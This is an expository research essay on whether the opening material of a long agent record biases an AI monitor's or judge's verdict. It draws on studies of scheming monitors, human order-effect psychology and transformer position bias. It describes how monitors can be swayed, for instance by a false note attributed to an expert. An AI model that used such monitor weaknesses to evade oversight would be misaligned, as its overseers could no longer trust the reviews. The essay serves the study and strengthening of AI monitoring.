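# Whether early content in a long agent record sways an AI reviewer's verdict

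## How AI models review agent records, and how to test for an order effect

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a database or a web browser. Each run produces an agent record, or trajectory, which is an ordered log of the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues note in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) that there are now too many of these records, and that they are too long, for people to grade by hand. Developers therefore increasingly give them to another AI model, the reviewer. A reviewer is called a monitor if it looks for harmful acts and a judge if it grades success or quality.

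The reviewer usually gets the record in chronological order, so it sees the task set-up and the agent's early work first, sometimes long before the step that matters. Whether that early material sways the verdict is an open question, and testing it is harder than it looks.

### What goes in and what comes out

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) represents a record as a goal, a series of steps and a final reply. Each step has a thought, a tool call and an observation, which is the tool's output. The test bed is a simulated customer-support desk, where a correct refund takes six steps: verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, pay, and reply. In one type of fault, the agent pays without checking eligibility but sends the customer exactly the same reply as in a correct run. The decisive evidence (the part of a record that determines the correct verdict) is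 then a refund call with no eligibility check before it. A judge that sees only the request and the reply cannot see this evidence.

Designers choose how much the reviewer sees. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) build monitors for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of aims that conflict with what people asked for. They remove the agent's private reasoning and keep the user messages, tool calls and outputs, arguing that written reasoning can be unfaithful or illegible. Brown and colleagues instead give their judges the full record, plus tools to run code or query the database that the agent worked on.

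Storf and colleagues define a monitor as a model paired with a prompt. The same model with a different prompt is in effect a different reviewer, so a result about one may not hold for the other. The prompt typically contains instructions, the record, and the required form of the answer. The simplest answer is yes or no, but many monitors return a suspicion score instead. Under the prompt in *PreAct-Bench* (2026), the model writes out its thoughts and then gives a number from 0 to 100, where 0 means certainty that the agent did nothing unacceptable, 50 means no idea, and 100 means certainty that it did something unacceptable. Storf and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 10 and record a 5 when they cannot extract a valid score. Mohammadi's step-checking judges return a verdict, the failing step, the type of fault, a confidence level, and a rationale.

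A score becomes a flag only once someone picks a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off raises both the catch rate (the share of records with a real fault that the reviewer flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of faultless records it flags). Storf and colleagues care mostly about performance at low false-alarm rates because scheming should be rare, so even a slightly imprecise monitor would overwhelm the people who check its flags with false alarms.

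A reviewer can also read the record in parts or more than once. Chunking splits the record into pieces for separate review. Incremental review repeats the review at several points as the record grows. In multi-pass review, one or more reviewers read the record more than once before the verdict, with different tasks or a fresh start. Each method changes what the reviewer has already read when it reaches the decisive evidence.

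### Four effects that are easy to confuse

A primacy effect means that material affects the final verdict more when the reviewer reads it early than when it reads the same material late. A recency effect is the reverse. One possible cause of a primacy effect is anchoring, the pull of a judgment toward a value or conclusion the reviewer saw beforehand, even an irrelevant one.

Remembering early items better is different from giving them more weight in a verdict. In *Lost in the Middle* (2025), a recurrent network that processes text from left to right recalled the start of a list almost perfectly, while T5, a model whose encoder takes in the list in both directions, was about equally likely to begin its recall anywhere. A recall test like this can't show whether early content sways a verdict, because a reviewer could retrieve every line of a record and still give the opening too much weight,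 or lose track of the opening and still be influenced by the impression it left.

The largest body of evidence on order effects in AI judges concerns a preference for the first of two options. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, had twelve judges compare pairs of answers in both orders. On average, the judges chose the first slot both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot both times in 4.2%, and they gave the same verdict in both orders in only 64.8%. The preference for the first slot was large in small models such as Qwen2.5-7B and close to zero in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, while GPT-5 slightly preferred the second. Newer releases have since replaced all of these models. Some judges strongly prefer the second slot. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent answers on 908 comparisons, choosing the second slot both times in 794 of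 them and the first slot both times in one. So there is no general rule that AI judges favour whichever option comes first. A reviewer reading a single agent record also has no slots to choose between, so applying these results to agent records is a guess.

Context degradation means that a model uses its input less reliably as the input gets longer. It is the easiest of these effects to mistake for primacy, because adding material before the decisive evidence changes what the reviewer reads first, makes the record longer, and pushes the evidence deeper. If the catch rate then drops, any of these changes could be the cause. Length is a concern because records of real coding sessions can be many times longer than the synthetic records that Storf and colleagues generated, which had median lengths of about 4,500 and 21,800 tokens (word pieces).

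### The order test

To isolate primacy, an experimenter has to move one block of material and hold everything else still. The block should lean toward a verdict without settling it. The procedure would go roughly like this:

1. Take a record with a known fault and note how deep the decisive evidence sits. Make a clean twin, a copy that differs only in lacking the fault.
2. Reserve two slots of equal length, one at the very start and one at the very end. Put the block in one slot and neutral filler in the other.
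3. Swap the contents of the slots. Because the slots are equally long, nothing between them moves: the total length is the same and the decisive evidence stays at the same depth.
4. Send each version to the reviewer in a separate call, several times over, and compare catch rates and false-alarm rates between the two arrangements.

Another version with filler in both slots shows whether the block affects the verdict at all. Repeating the test with a block that leans the other way also helps. If favourable material lowers the number of flags more when it comes first, and suspicious material raises it more when it comes first, primacy is a good explanation. If both blocks lower the number when they come first, something else about the opening position is causing the effect.

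*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (Fitch, 2026) shows why this kind of crossing matters. Fitch gave a small model, Gemma 4-e4b, two short documents that recommended different words, and varied both which document came first and which word was labeled "recent". Swapping only the order would not have separated the model's tendency to choose particular words from its response to the labels. Testing all four combinations cancels out that word preference.

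Agent records are chronological, so a stretch of log that depends on earlier tool results will make no sense if it is moved to the front. The test can therefore move only fairly self-contained blocks, which limits how far its result would generalise to the openings of ordinary records.

The test includes clean twins because a catch rate means little by itself. As *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) puts it, a reviewer that flags every answer "catches every fault and is of no use". An order test should also copy that paper's strict scoring, which counts a flag as a catch only if the reviewer identifies the right fault for the right reason. Clean twins have already been used to study other questions. For example, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) use them in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* to study how many actions a monitor should check at once.

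Nobody appears to have run the order test on long agent records. The closest experiment is in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), where a search agent answers a question about a fictional event. Of the 20 documents available, two support a wrong answer, three support the right one and the rest are neutral. The first page of results holds the same three documents in both arms, and only the order of the right and wrong ones differs. This is the right kind of manipulation, but the agent sees a page of search results instead of a long record, can go on to read more documents, and is asked for a fact rather than a verdict on somebody's conduct.

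Suppose someone runs the test with a block that leans toward a favourable verdict and gets the following invented results. The reviewer catches 70% of the faulty records when the block comes first and 85% when it comes last. It raises false alarms on 10% of the clean twins with the block first and 12% with it last. The 15-point gap in catches is in the direction that primacy predicts. But false alarms are also slightly lower with the block first, so perhaps the reviewer flagged less of everything. Working out how much of the gap this explains requires two more quantities.

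### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers, treats the reviewer as having some amount of evidence of a fault for each record and flagging when that amount passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the reviewer tells faulty records from clean ones, whatever its readiness to flag. The criterion, written c, is how much suspicion it needs before it flags. With the standard formulas, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) give in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*,

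d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. d′ is the distance between the evidence distributions for clean and faulty records, in units of their spread, and c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A reviewer with a positive c is reluctant to flag records, while one with a negative c flags them readily. The formulas assume that both distributions are normal and equally wide. They also fail at rates of exactly 0% or 100%, where z is infinite, so researchers apply a small correction.

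| Case (all invented) | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block first | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Block last | 85% | 12% | 2.21 | 0.07 |
| Neutral threshold | 84% | 16% | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| Strict threshold | 50% | 2.3% | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The bottom two rows show how badly a catch rate can mislead. The catch rate falls from 84% to 50%, but d′ stays near 2, so the reviewer still separates faulty from clean records as well as before. It catches fewer faults because it needs more suspicion before it flags a record, and a lower cut-off would bring the catches back. Some studies prefer a simpler measure, catch rate minus false-alarm rate, but this also drops, from 68 points to about 48, so it does not cleanly distinguish a stricter cut-off from a weaker ability to detect faults.

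In the order test, by contrast, d′ does drop when the block comes first, from 2.21 to 1.81. A reviewer that kept a d′ of 2.21 and only became strict enough to bring false alarms down to 10% would still catch about 82% of the faults. So roughly 3 of the 15 lost points come from extra reluctance to flag, and the other 12 from a poorer separation of faulty from clean. (The rise in c looks bigger than that suggests, because the midpoint from which c is measured shifts whenever d′ changes.)

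If the experimenter used 200 faulty and 200 clean records in each arrangement and treated the arrangements as independent, the gap in catch rates would be well outside the range expected by chance. The gap in d′ would fall just short of that, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.8. Using the same records in both arrangements should narrow the interval somewhat. A study large enough to detect an order effect can easily be too small to determine what kind of effect it is.

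Separating sensitivity (d′) from criterion (c) has already changed how real results are read. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five AI reviewers recommendations with more or less elaborate accounts of how an assistant had checked them. As the accounts became more elaborate, accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, but d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68 and c moved from −0.94 to −1.58. The reviewers had become more willing to reject work, but no worse at telling good work from bad. Order can also affect the criterion more than sensitivity. In *Represented but misread* (2026), changing the order of the answer options moved the models' criterion by 0.78 on average and d′ by only 0.16, with no consistent direction. That study reordered answer options rather than parts of a record, but its result makes it plausible that some of what looks like primacy in a reviewer is a shift in readiness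 to flag.

### What the three views predict

On the first view, the opening of a record anchors the verdict. The reviewer forms an early impression and reads later evidence in light of it, so it may see the decisive evidence and still give it too little weight. This view predicts a gap like the invented one. A favourable block would lower the catch rate more at the start of the record than at the end, and a suspicious block would produce more flags, including false alarms, at the start than at the end.

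The second view is that reviewers miss things because records are long and evidence sits in the middle, and that what the opening says hardly matters. If so, the order test should show little or no difference between the arrangements, since it holds both the record's length and the evidence's depth constant. Lengthening the records or moving the decisive evidence toward the middle would lower catch rates in both arrangements.

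According to the third view, a claim's content and apparent source matter more than its position. Brown and colleagues provide the clearest support for this. They tested four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that one false note attributed to a domain expert overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had got right without it. If this view is right, moving the block from one end of the record to the other may change some verdicts, but replacing it with neutral filler or attributing the same claim to a less credible source should have a much larger effect.

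## The case for first impressions: what order does to human judges

The idea that a record's opening anchors the verdict comes largely from research on people. Psychologists have run versions of the order test since the 1940s, using material much shorter than an agent record, such as a few adjectives, a page of company news or a series of coloured beads. Order often affects people's judgments in these experiments, but whether the beginning or the end has more influence depends on how people receive the material and when they have to judge it. The research therefore supports the idea only to the extent that reviewing a record resembles the tasks in which the beginning had more influence.

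### Reversing a list of traits

In *Forming Impressions of Personality*, Asch (1946) had an experimenter read a list of an imaginary person's traits to college students twice, pausing about five seconds between words. After the second reading, the students wrote a short sketch of the person and chose fitting traits from a checklist. To test the effect of order, Asch gave 34 students the list *intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious* and another 24 the same six words in reverse.

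Most students who heard *intelligent* first described an able person whose shortcomings did not outweigh his merits, while most who heard *envious* first described someone whose serious difficulties hampered his abilities. Students also tended to treat the middle words, *impulsive* and *critical*, as good qualities after a favourable start and as bad ones after an unfavourable start.

Asch also tried both orders on the same people. Another 24 students heard the list that began with *envious*, wrote a sketch, and then did the same for the reversed list. Fourteen said their impression had changed and ten said it had not. That is a weaker effect than the group results suggest, especially since the direct question may have prompted some students to report a change. Some of the ten said they had waited for the whole list before making up their minds, so at least some people can hold off judgment,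 or think they can.

Asch argued that the first words set a direction, and that listeners then fit later words to it where they can. This would explain why the same six words can give different impressions in different orders, which wouldn't happen if an impression were just the sum of its parts. On this account, position matters only indirectly, through how the content of an early item bears on the items that follow. The equivalent in an agent record would be a deleted file that looks like tidying up if the record opens with careful work, and like concealment if it opens with something suspicious.

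Another of Asch's experiments shows this change in meaning more directly. Students gave synonyms for *calm* and *strong* after hearing either *kind, wise, honest* or *cruel, shrewd, unscrupulous*. Their synonyms for *strong* included "fearless" and "helpful" after the kind opening, and "ruthless" and "overbearing" after the cruel one. This is evidence that context changes meaning, but because the two openings had different content, it doesn't show that early context changes meaning more than late context does.

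The experiment most like a faulty agent record used six mostly favourable traits and one dubious one, *evasive*, which came either last or first. The list ending with *evasive* still tended to give the better impression, but less clearly. Some students who heard *evasive* last played it down or ignored it, while others said it overturned everything they had thought until then. The primacy view depends on discounting the late trait being the common reaction, and Asch's report doesn't settle how common each reaction was.

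The opening also seems to have less influence when people don't connect it with what follows. Asch read 52 students the three more favourable traits from the original list as a description of one person and the other three as a description of another, then told them that both lists described the same person. Of these students, 32 had difficulty forming a single impression, compared with 9 of the 24 who had heard all six traits as one description. Most of the 32 said the two halves contradicted each other, but only two students in the comparison group did.

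There is little replication evidence for these order effects. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, an entry in an atlas of replication attempts, lists three studies, but only one concerns order. In that study, Sullivan (2018) found a small primacy effect and no evidence for a pragmatic explanation, such as listeners taking the order of the items as a hint about their importance. The other two concern Asch's separate claim that swapping *warm* for *cold* in a list transforms the whole impression. One of these, by Nauts and colleagues, reported no "primacy-of-warmth effect", but "primacy" there means that warmth matters more than other traits, wherever it appears in the list, so the result is not a failure to replicate the order effect.

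Primacy also occurs when people average numbers, which Asch's explanation does not easily cover. In *Number averaging behavior* (1970), people received a series of numbers one at a time and guessed the average only at the end. Earlier numbers had more weight in both experiments. A 7 does not mean something different because a 3 came before it, so the likelier cause is that people attended less to the later numbers or adjusted too little for them. If the opening of a record changes how an AI reviewer interprets later material, it should have most influence when the decisive evidence is ambiguous and little when it is plain. If the reviewer's attention fades instead, it could give too little weight even to plain evidence.

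### Anchoring on a number

Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) group explanations of primacy by mechanism. The most popular group is biased search from memory, and they name anchoring and adjustment as by far the most prominent explanation in it. In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. They then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people whose wheel landed on 10 and 45% among people whose wheel landed on 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

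The wheel experiment shows that an irrelevant number can sway a judgment, but it doesn't test the effect of order. Every participant saw the number before estimating, and there was no comparison group that saw it after considering other evidence.

Tversky and Kahneman did vary order in another experiment. They gave high school students five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending version and 512 for the ascending one (the correct answer is 40,320). Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and then extrapolated too little. This primacy effect is large, but it comes from a time limit that stopped the students from using most of the numbers. It would carry over to an AI reviewer only if the reviewer did something similar, such as settling on a provisional verdict early and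 then adjusting it too little.

### The belief-adjustment model

Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, published in 1992, turns anchoring and adjustment into an equation for a whole series of items:

S_k = S_{k−1} + w_k[s(x_k) − R]

S_k is the strength of a belief, from 0 to 1, after item k. The old belief, S_{k−1}, is the anchor. The strength of the new item, judged by itself, is s(x_k), and R is the reference point the person compares it with. The weight w_k, also from 0 to 1, controls how far the belief moves.

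The model has two ways of encoding evidence. In evaluation mode, each item counts for or against a hypothesis, so s(x_k) runs from −1 to +1 and R is 0. In estimation mode, the person estimates a quantity. Items have values from 0 to 1 and R is the current belief, so each new item moves the belief partway toward its own value, as in a moving average. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) uses evaluation mode for a task with a single hypothesis, whether a hidden set of sticks is long on average. Asking whether an agent did something harmful has the same form, while asking what share of its steps were competent would be closer to estimation.

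The weight depends on the current belief and on whether the item is negative or positive relative to R:

w_k = αS_{k−1} if s(x_k) ≤ R

w_k = β(1 − S_{k−1}) if s(x_k) > R

Here α is the person's sensitivity to negative evidence and β is their sensitivity to positive evidence, both between 0 and 1. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) explain in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* that this leads to a contrast effect. The stronger a belief already is, the more a negative item lowers it and the less a positive item raises it.

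For example, someone in evaluation mode might start at 0.5, with both sensitivities at 1, and judge two items, one with a strength of +0.6 and the other −0.6.

| Order | Start | After one item | After both items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive, then negative | 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| Negative, then positive | 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

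The later item has more influence on the final belief in both orders. A good start raises the belief to 0.80, but the negative item then lowers it by more than it would lower a weaker belief. So the model produces recency here, even though it uses the previous belief as an anchor.

For any positive item of strength a and negative item of strength −b, the final belief is higher by exactly αβab when the positive item comes second, whatever the starting belief. In the example, the difference is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The recency effect is therefore larger when the conflicting items are stronger. If both items point the same way, their order doesn't change the final belief as long as the sensitivities stay fixed.

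*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found that when evidence conflicted, people gave more weight to the items they saw later (a recency effect). The effect was larger when the items differed more in subjective value. Training people to do the task and assess the evidence did not get rid of it.

The equation can also give primacy if sensitivity falls as items accumulate. Suppose the person in the example reacts to the first item with a sensitivity of 1 but to the second with only 0.3. The final belief is then 0.66 when the positive item comes first and 0.34 when it comes second, so the first item has more influence. The two orders give the same final belief when sensitivity to the second item is 0.625. Whether a long series leads to primacy or recency therefore depends on how quickly sensitivity falls, which the basic equation does not specify.

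So far the person has been updating after every item. Hogarth and Einhorn separate this from judging once at the end, when the person adjusts the starting belief in a single step based on an overall impression of the evidence:

S_k = S_0 + w_k[s(x_1, …, x_k) − R]

If the overall impression is a plain average, the +0.6 and −0.6 cancel out and the belief stays at 0.5 in either order. Explaining primacy requires a further assumption, such as early items counting for more. So when someone judges only at the end, any order effect depends on how they form the overall impression as the material comes in.

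The weak evidence study describes a later variant of the model in which the reference point, R, depends on earlier evidence and sets the minimum strength an item needs to count as support. If R is 0.3, an item of strength +0.1 lowers the belief even though it is mildly positive. A strong opening could therefore raise the standard for what follows and make the rest of a record look worse, which is the opposite of what Asch's explanation suggests.

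Baird and Zelin (2000), in *The Effects of Information Ordering on Investor Perceptions*, describe what the 1992 model predicts for different tasks. They call a series long if it has more than 12 items, and a task complex if it involves unfamiliar material or a large amount of information.

| Evidence | Length | Task | Judging after each item | Judging once at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
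| Mixed | Short | Simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Mixed | Short | Complex | Recency | Recency |
| Mixed | Long | Either | Primacy | Primacy |
| All one way | Short | Simple | No effect | Primacy |
| All one way | Short | Complex | No effect | No effect |
| All one way | Long | Either | Primacy | Primacy |

Baird and Zelin tested how order affects judgment when people read a short, simple series of mixed evidence and make one judgment at the end. They gave 92 part-time MBA students a company president's letter with six positive and six negative statements. The positive statements came first for 47 students and last for the other 45. The students then rated the company on 38 statements using a seven-point scale.

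Participants who saw the good news first gave higher ratings for both past performance (4.04 against 3.77) and future prospects (3.59 against 3.35). Order explained only about 3% and 5% of the variation in these ratings, respectively. Baird and Zelin used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. With a two-tailed test, the result for past performance would not be significant at the usual 5% level. The results fit the model, but they are weak evidence for a small effect.

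### Recency in auditors, investors and bead-drawing tasks

Auditors seem a better human comparison for AI reviewers than students rating imaginary people, because their job is to examine evidence and decide whether something is wrong. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) describes auditors as updating their beliefs sequentially and reports that later evidence has more influence. Experience may not reduce order effects much. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, by Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts, order affected experienced tax professionals' judgments about ambiguous cases, while what the client wanted did not. Inexperienced professionals showed the reverse.

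Accounting researchers have tested the model many times. *Belief Revision in Accounting* (Kahle, Pinsker and Pennington, 2005) describes some of the results as mixed and points out that most studies look at one variable in isolation. This leaves a gap, because the predictions in the table are mostly about combinations of variables. For example, the model predicts that length cancels the effect of complexity.

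The model's prediction of primacy in long series matters most for agent records, and it has done badly in experiments. *An Examination of Order Effects on Investors' Judgments in an Emerging Market* (El-Gazzar, Saleh and Ibrahim, 2018) summarises experiments by Pinsker in which nonprofessional investors judged a stock price from a stream of good and bad disclosures. Pinsker found weak recency when ten disclosures of one kind were followed by ten of the other, and strong recency with twenty of each. The model predicts primacy in both cases. In a later experiment by Daigle, Pinsker and Pitre, also with a long series, investors showed primacy at first and recency later.

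El-Gazzar and colleagues report strong primacy in their own experiment, but it adds little to the evidence for primacy. They ran three small markets with seven traders each and compared prices in the first and last trading periods. The price rose 5.8%, from about 120 to 126.5, when good news came first, and fell 1.7%, from about 127 to 124.6, when bad news did. The starting prices, set before any news arrived, differed much more than the final prices, so most of the apparent order effect comes from where the markets started.

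*Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a meta-analysis aimed at intelligence analysts, likewise concludes that the evidence undermines key assumptions of the belief-adjustment model. It suggests that the volume and type of information, accountability, and whether people have to rely on recall all affect the size or direction of order effects. The table is therefore more useful as a list of factors that might matter than as a guide to whether early or late information will have more influence.

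Recency also has another possible source. In base-rate neglect, people give too little weight to what they already had reason to believe. If they do this every time new evidence arrives, old evidence loses weight again and again. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, express this as

logit(new belief) = ω₁ · logit(old belief) + ω₂ · logit(evidence)

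where logit converts a probability to log-odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence simply add up. An ideal reasoner has both weights at 1. If ω₁ is below 1, an item loses a fixed fraction of its weight with every later item. At 0.88, the value in their simulations, the first of eight items ends up with about 41% of the weight of the last (0.88 multiplied by itself seven times).

The experiment used two boxes, one with mostly blue beads and one with mostly green. The computer chose a box at random and drew eight beads from it one by one. Participants estimated the probability of each box before the first bead and after every draw. To isolate the effect of order, the sequences came in pairs with the same beads in opposite orders. The 151 participants in the first study gave more weight to recent beads, and a second study confirmed this.

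The beads already drawn stayed visible on the screen, so forgetting them can't fully explain the effect. Ashinoff and colleagues found support for a different explanation, that people sensibly discount their earlier belief because they hold it only imprecisely. But participants had to state a new belief after every bead, so the results are weak evidence about someone who sees all eight and answers once.

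### Causal judgments over minutes and over weeks

Studies of how people judge cause and effect usually show participants a cause that has one effect in half of a series and the opposite effect in the other half, so its average effect is zero. A positive or negative final judgment then shows which half had more influence. Rottman and Zhang (2025), in *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, cite nine papers that found primacy and five that found recency, with two papers on both lists. They say the effects are usually subtle, with participants leaning toward one half without disregarding the other.

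Some of the disagreement may come from differences in mental load. According to Rottman and Zhang, people with more working memory tend to show slightly more primacy, and tasks that load working memory push people toward recency. The proposed reason is that holding on to a strong first hypothesis takes working memory, and people who can't manage it fall back on the simpler process of updating a running estimate, which favours whatever came last.

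Rottman and Zhang spread their experiment over days on participants' phones, because people usually learn about things like medicines over weeks, not minutes. They found that people could notice a causal relation getting stronger or weaker, which they could not do if they kept only a single running estimate. An earlier study of theirs had shown hints of a shift toward recency over longer periods. Participants in that study remembered all the events well, but they seem to have given the early ones less weight in their judgments.

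The wording of the question also matters. In a study by Matute and colleagues that Rottman and Zhang set out to extend, participants roughly averaged all the evidence when judging how strong a cause was, but gave recent evidence more weight when predicting what would happen next. A reviewer asked whether an agent did anything harmful at any point might therefore show a different order effect from one asked whether the agent can be trusted with the next task.

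### Which human conditions resemble reviewing an agent record

In the simplest kind of review, the reviewer gets the whole record at once, then gives a single verdict. The evidence in the record is mixed, since most records contain plenty of competent work even if one step is harmful. The step-by-step column of Baird and Zelin's table and most of the evidence for recency in the bead task do not apply to this kind of review, because they are closer to incremental review.

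The model's prediction for agent records depends on what counts as an item. If every tool call counts, almost any real agent record is a long series, and the model predicts primacy. But most tool calls have no bearing on whether the agent did something wrong. If only the relevant steps count, a record with hundreds of steps may be a short series embedded in a complex task, for which the model predicts recency. The model doesn't specify which way to count, so anyone who cites it as support for primacy in AI reviewers is choosing how to count.

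Bond and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that judges who form an opinion while reading tend to favor early content (primacy), while those who form one afterwards from memory tend to favor late content (recency). An AI reviewer with the whole record in its input doesn't have to rely on memory in the human sense, so the recency finding is less applicable to it. But this doesn't establish that the reviewer forms an opinion early.

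Asch's trait lists, the number-averaging task and the president's letter are the closest matches to a single verdict at the end of a record, and all of them found primacy. Where researchers have measured the size of the effect with reasonable care, it was small. The tasks were also very short, at least the two with known lengths (six or seven words and twelve sentences), and Pinsker's experiments, which are the closest to agent records in length, found recency. Given the human evidence, a large primacy effect in AI reviewers would be surprising, but a small one would not, and recency would not be shocking either.

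Most of these studies also measured how favourable a judgment was, with no correct answer to compare it to. A judge who rates the same company 0.27 points higher when the good news comes first might be worse at telling good companies from bad ones (a loss of sensitivity), or might just be more generous to all of them (a shift in criterion). The studies that used trait lists or the president's letter can't distinguish between the two.

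A language model may also lean differently from people on the same material. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude rate Asch-style candidates one at a time, and all three more often preferred the version with the negative traits first, Gemini by 59% to 1.5%.

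## The case for first impressions: why language models may favour early text

A second reason the opening of a record could sway a verdict is that language models process text from left to right. Early text can affect how a model represents later text, but not the reverse. Some researchers argue that this makes primacy unavoidable. Their argument correctly describes how information flows inside a simplified model, but it doesn't establish that verdicts are biased toward early text. Experiments that changed the order of evidence and measured the resulting judgments have found primacy in some tasks and recency in others.

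### How early text feeds into later text

A language model splits its input into tokens and keeps a list of numbers, called a representation, for each one. It updates these representations in a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from some tokens into the representations of others. Most current models apply a causal mask, which limits each token's representation to information from that token and the ones before it.

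Suppose the input has three tokens and each one spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can use. After one layer, the third token's representation contains equal parts of all three. In the second layer, it again takes equal parts of three representations, but all of them contain some of the first token and only one contains any of the third, so the first token's share grows. The table shows the makeup of the third token's representation after each layer. That representation matters most for the answer because the model starts writing from the last position.

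| Layers | Share from first token | Share from second token | Share from third token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 78.7% | 17.6% | 3.7% |

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives the general formula for a long input. If x is a token's position, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and H is the number of layers, the token's influence is proportional to

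(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer, every position has the same influence. With two, the first tenth of the input has about 33% of the influence and the last tenth about 0.5%. With three, the first tenth has about 60%. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves a related result, that as layers are added, the context each token carries converges exponentially toward the first token, whatever the text is about.

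Other parts of the design counteract this effect. If it acted alone, the dozens of layers in a large model would make its answers depend on little except the first few words of the prompt. Residual connections carry each token's representation into the next layer, which preserves more of the token's own content. Positional encodings give the model each token's position, and MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* explains that encodings which link words more strongly to their neighbours can reduce the bias, although extra layers dilute this benefit. Training data can also add biases.

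*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) combines the effects of the mask, the residual connections and the positional encodings in one theory. It often predicts a U-shaped profile, in which early and late text both have more influence than text in the middle. The predictions closely matched the measured influence of input tokens across 30 combinations of model and dataset.

Even if an AI reviewer strongly favours the start of its input, the opening of the agent record might not benefit, because the input often begins with instructions. The first token also attracts attention for reasons unrelated to its meaning. According to *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), attention never updates the first token but every later token can draw on it, so training encourages the model to use it as an "attention sink", a place to put surplus attention. Heavy attention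 to the start is therefore poor evidence that the start has more influence on the verdict.

The causal mask also has an effect that seems more relevant to reviewers. When a model processes a command that deletes a file, it can draw on everything the agent did earlier, but it processed that earlier work without access to the deletion. This is a bit like Asch's explanation of primacy, in which people interpret later words in light of the impression they formed from the first ones. But we can't infer from this which way the verdict will move, since careful early work could make the deletion look routine or make it stand out. The model also writes its verdict after the whole record, when it can draw on both the early work and the deletion, and a model that reasons in writing first has more chances to reconsider.

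### Left-to-right models and T5 on a recall task

The best experimental evidence for a link between left-to-right processing and primacy comes from *Lost in the Middle*, in which researchers at Rutgers University trained several models from scratch to recall lists of 64 random nouns. Two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model, which all read from left to right, recalled nearly every noun when they could list them in any order. They strongly tended to begin with nouns from the start of the list. The recurrent network described earlier also had this tendency, but T5, whose encoder reads the list in both directions, did not.

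This fits the theory, but the recurrent network and T5 differ in much more than reading direction. A cleaner comparison would train the same architecture with and without a causal mask.

The training task also made a large difference. When the researchers trained the same GPT-2 and Llama designs to recall only the last one to seven items, the models favoured the end of the list. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks recalled both ends better than the middle. Left-to-right processing evidently doesn't force a model to favour early text, even in a simple memory task.

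The researchers also disrupted the layers with strong attention sinks. This removed the primacy effect and damaged recall across the whole list when the task was to recall every item, but made no significant difference when the task was to recall the last few. The first token therefore seems to help with retrieval in general, as well as passing on its own content. None of the tasks involved a verdict, and the models were tiny by current standards.

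### The argument in *Bias by Necessity*

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, make the boldest version of the claim. They argue that primacy and anchoring are mathematically unavoidable in any model with a causal mask. Their central quantity is positional privilege, Φ(j), which is the total attention that position j is expected to receive from itself and all later positions, summed over layers. If attention is spread evenly over n tokens in each of L layers,

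Φ(j) = L × (1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/n)

For eight tokens and one layer, the first position gets 2.72 and the last gets 0.125.

Wu and colleagues then state that privilege always falls from one position to the next, even when attention is uneven. This doesn't follow from their assumptions. The proof cancels the attention that later tokens give to the two positions it compares, which works only if they give both the same amount. For example, if the second and third of three tokens both put nearly all their attention on the second, then in one layer the first position has a privilege of about 1, the second about 2 and the third about 0. Elsewhere, Wu and colleagues assume that attention decays with distance, which also makes these amounts unequal.

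The theorem about primacy has a bigger problem with its definition. A model counts as having primacy bias if reversing its input changes the probability of some output. Since the definition uses only the absolute size of the change, a model that always gave the most weight to the last item would also qualify. The theorem therefore establishes only that order makes some difference for some input, which is nearly the same as one of its assumptions, that the output depends on position as well as content. It doesn't establish the direction of the effect or a minimum size for it.

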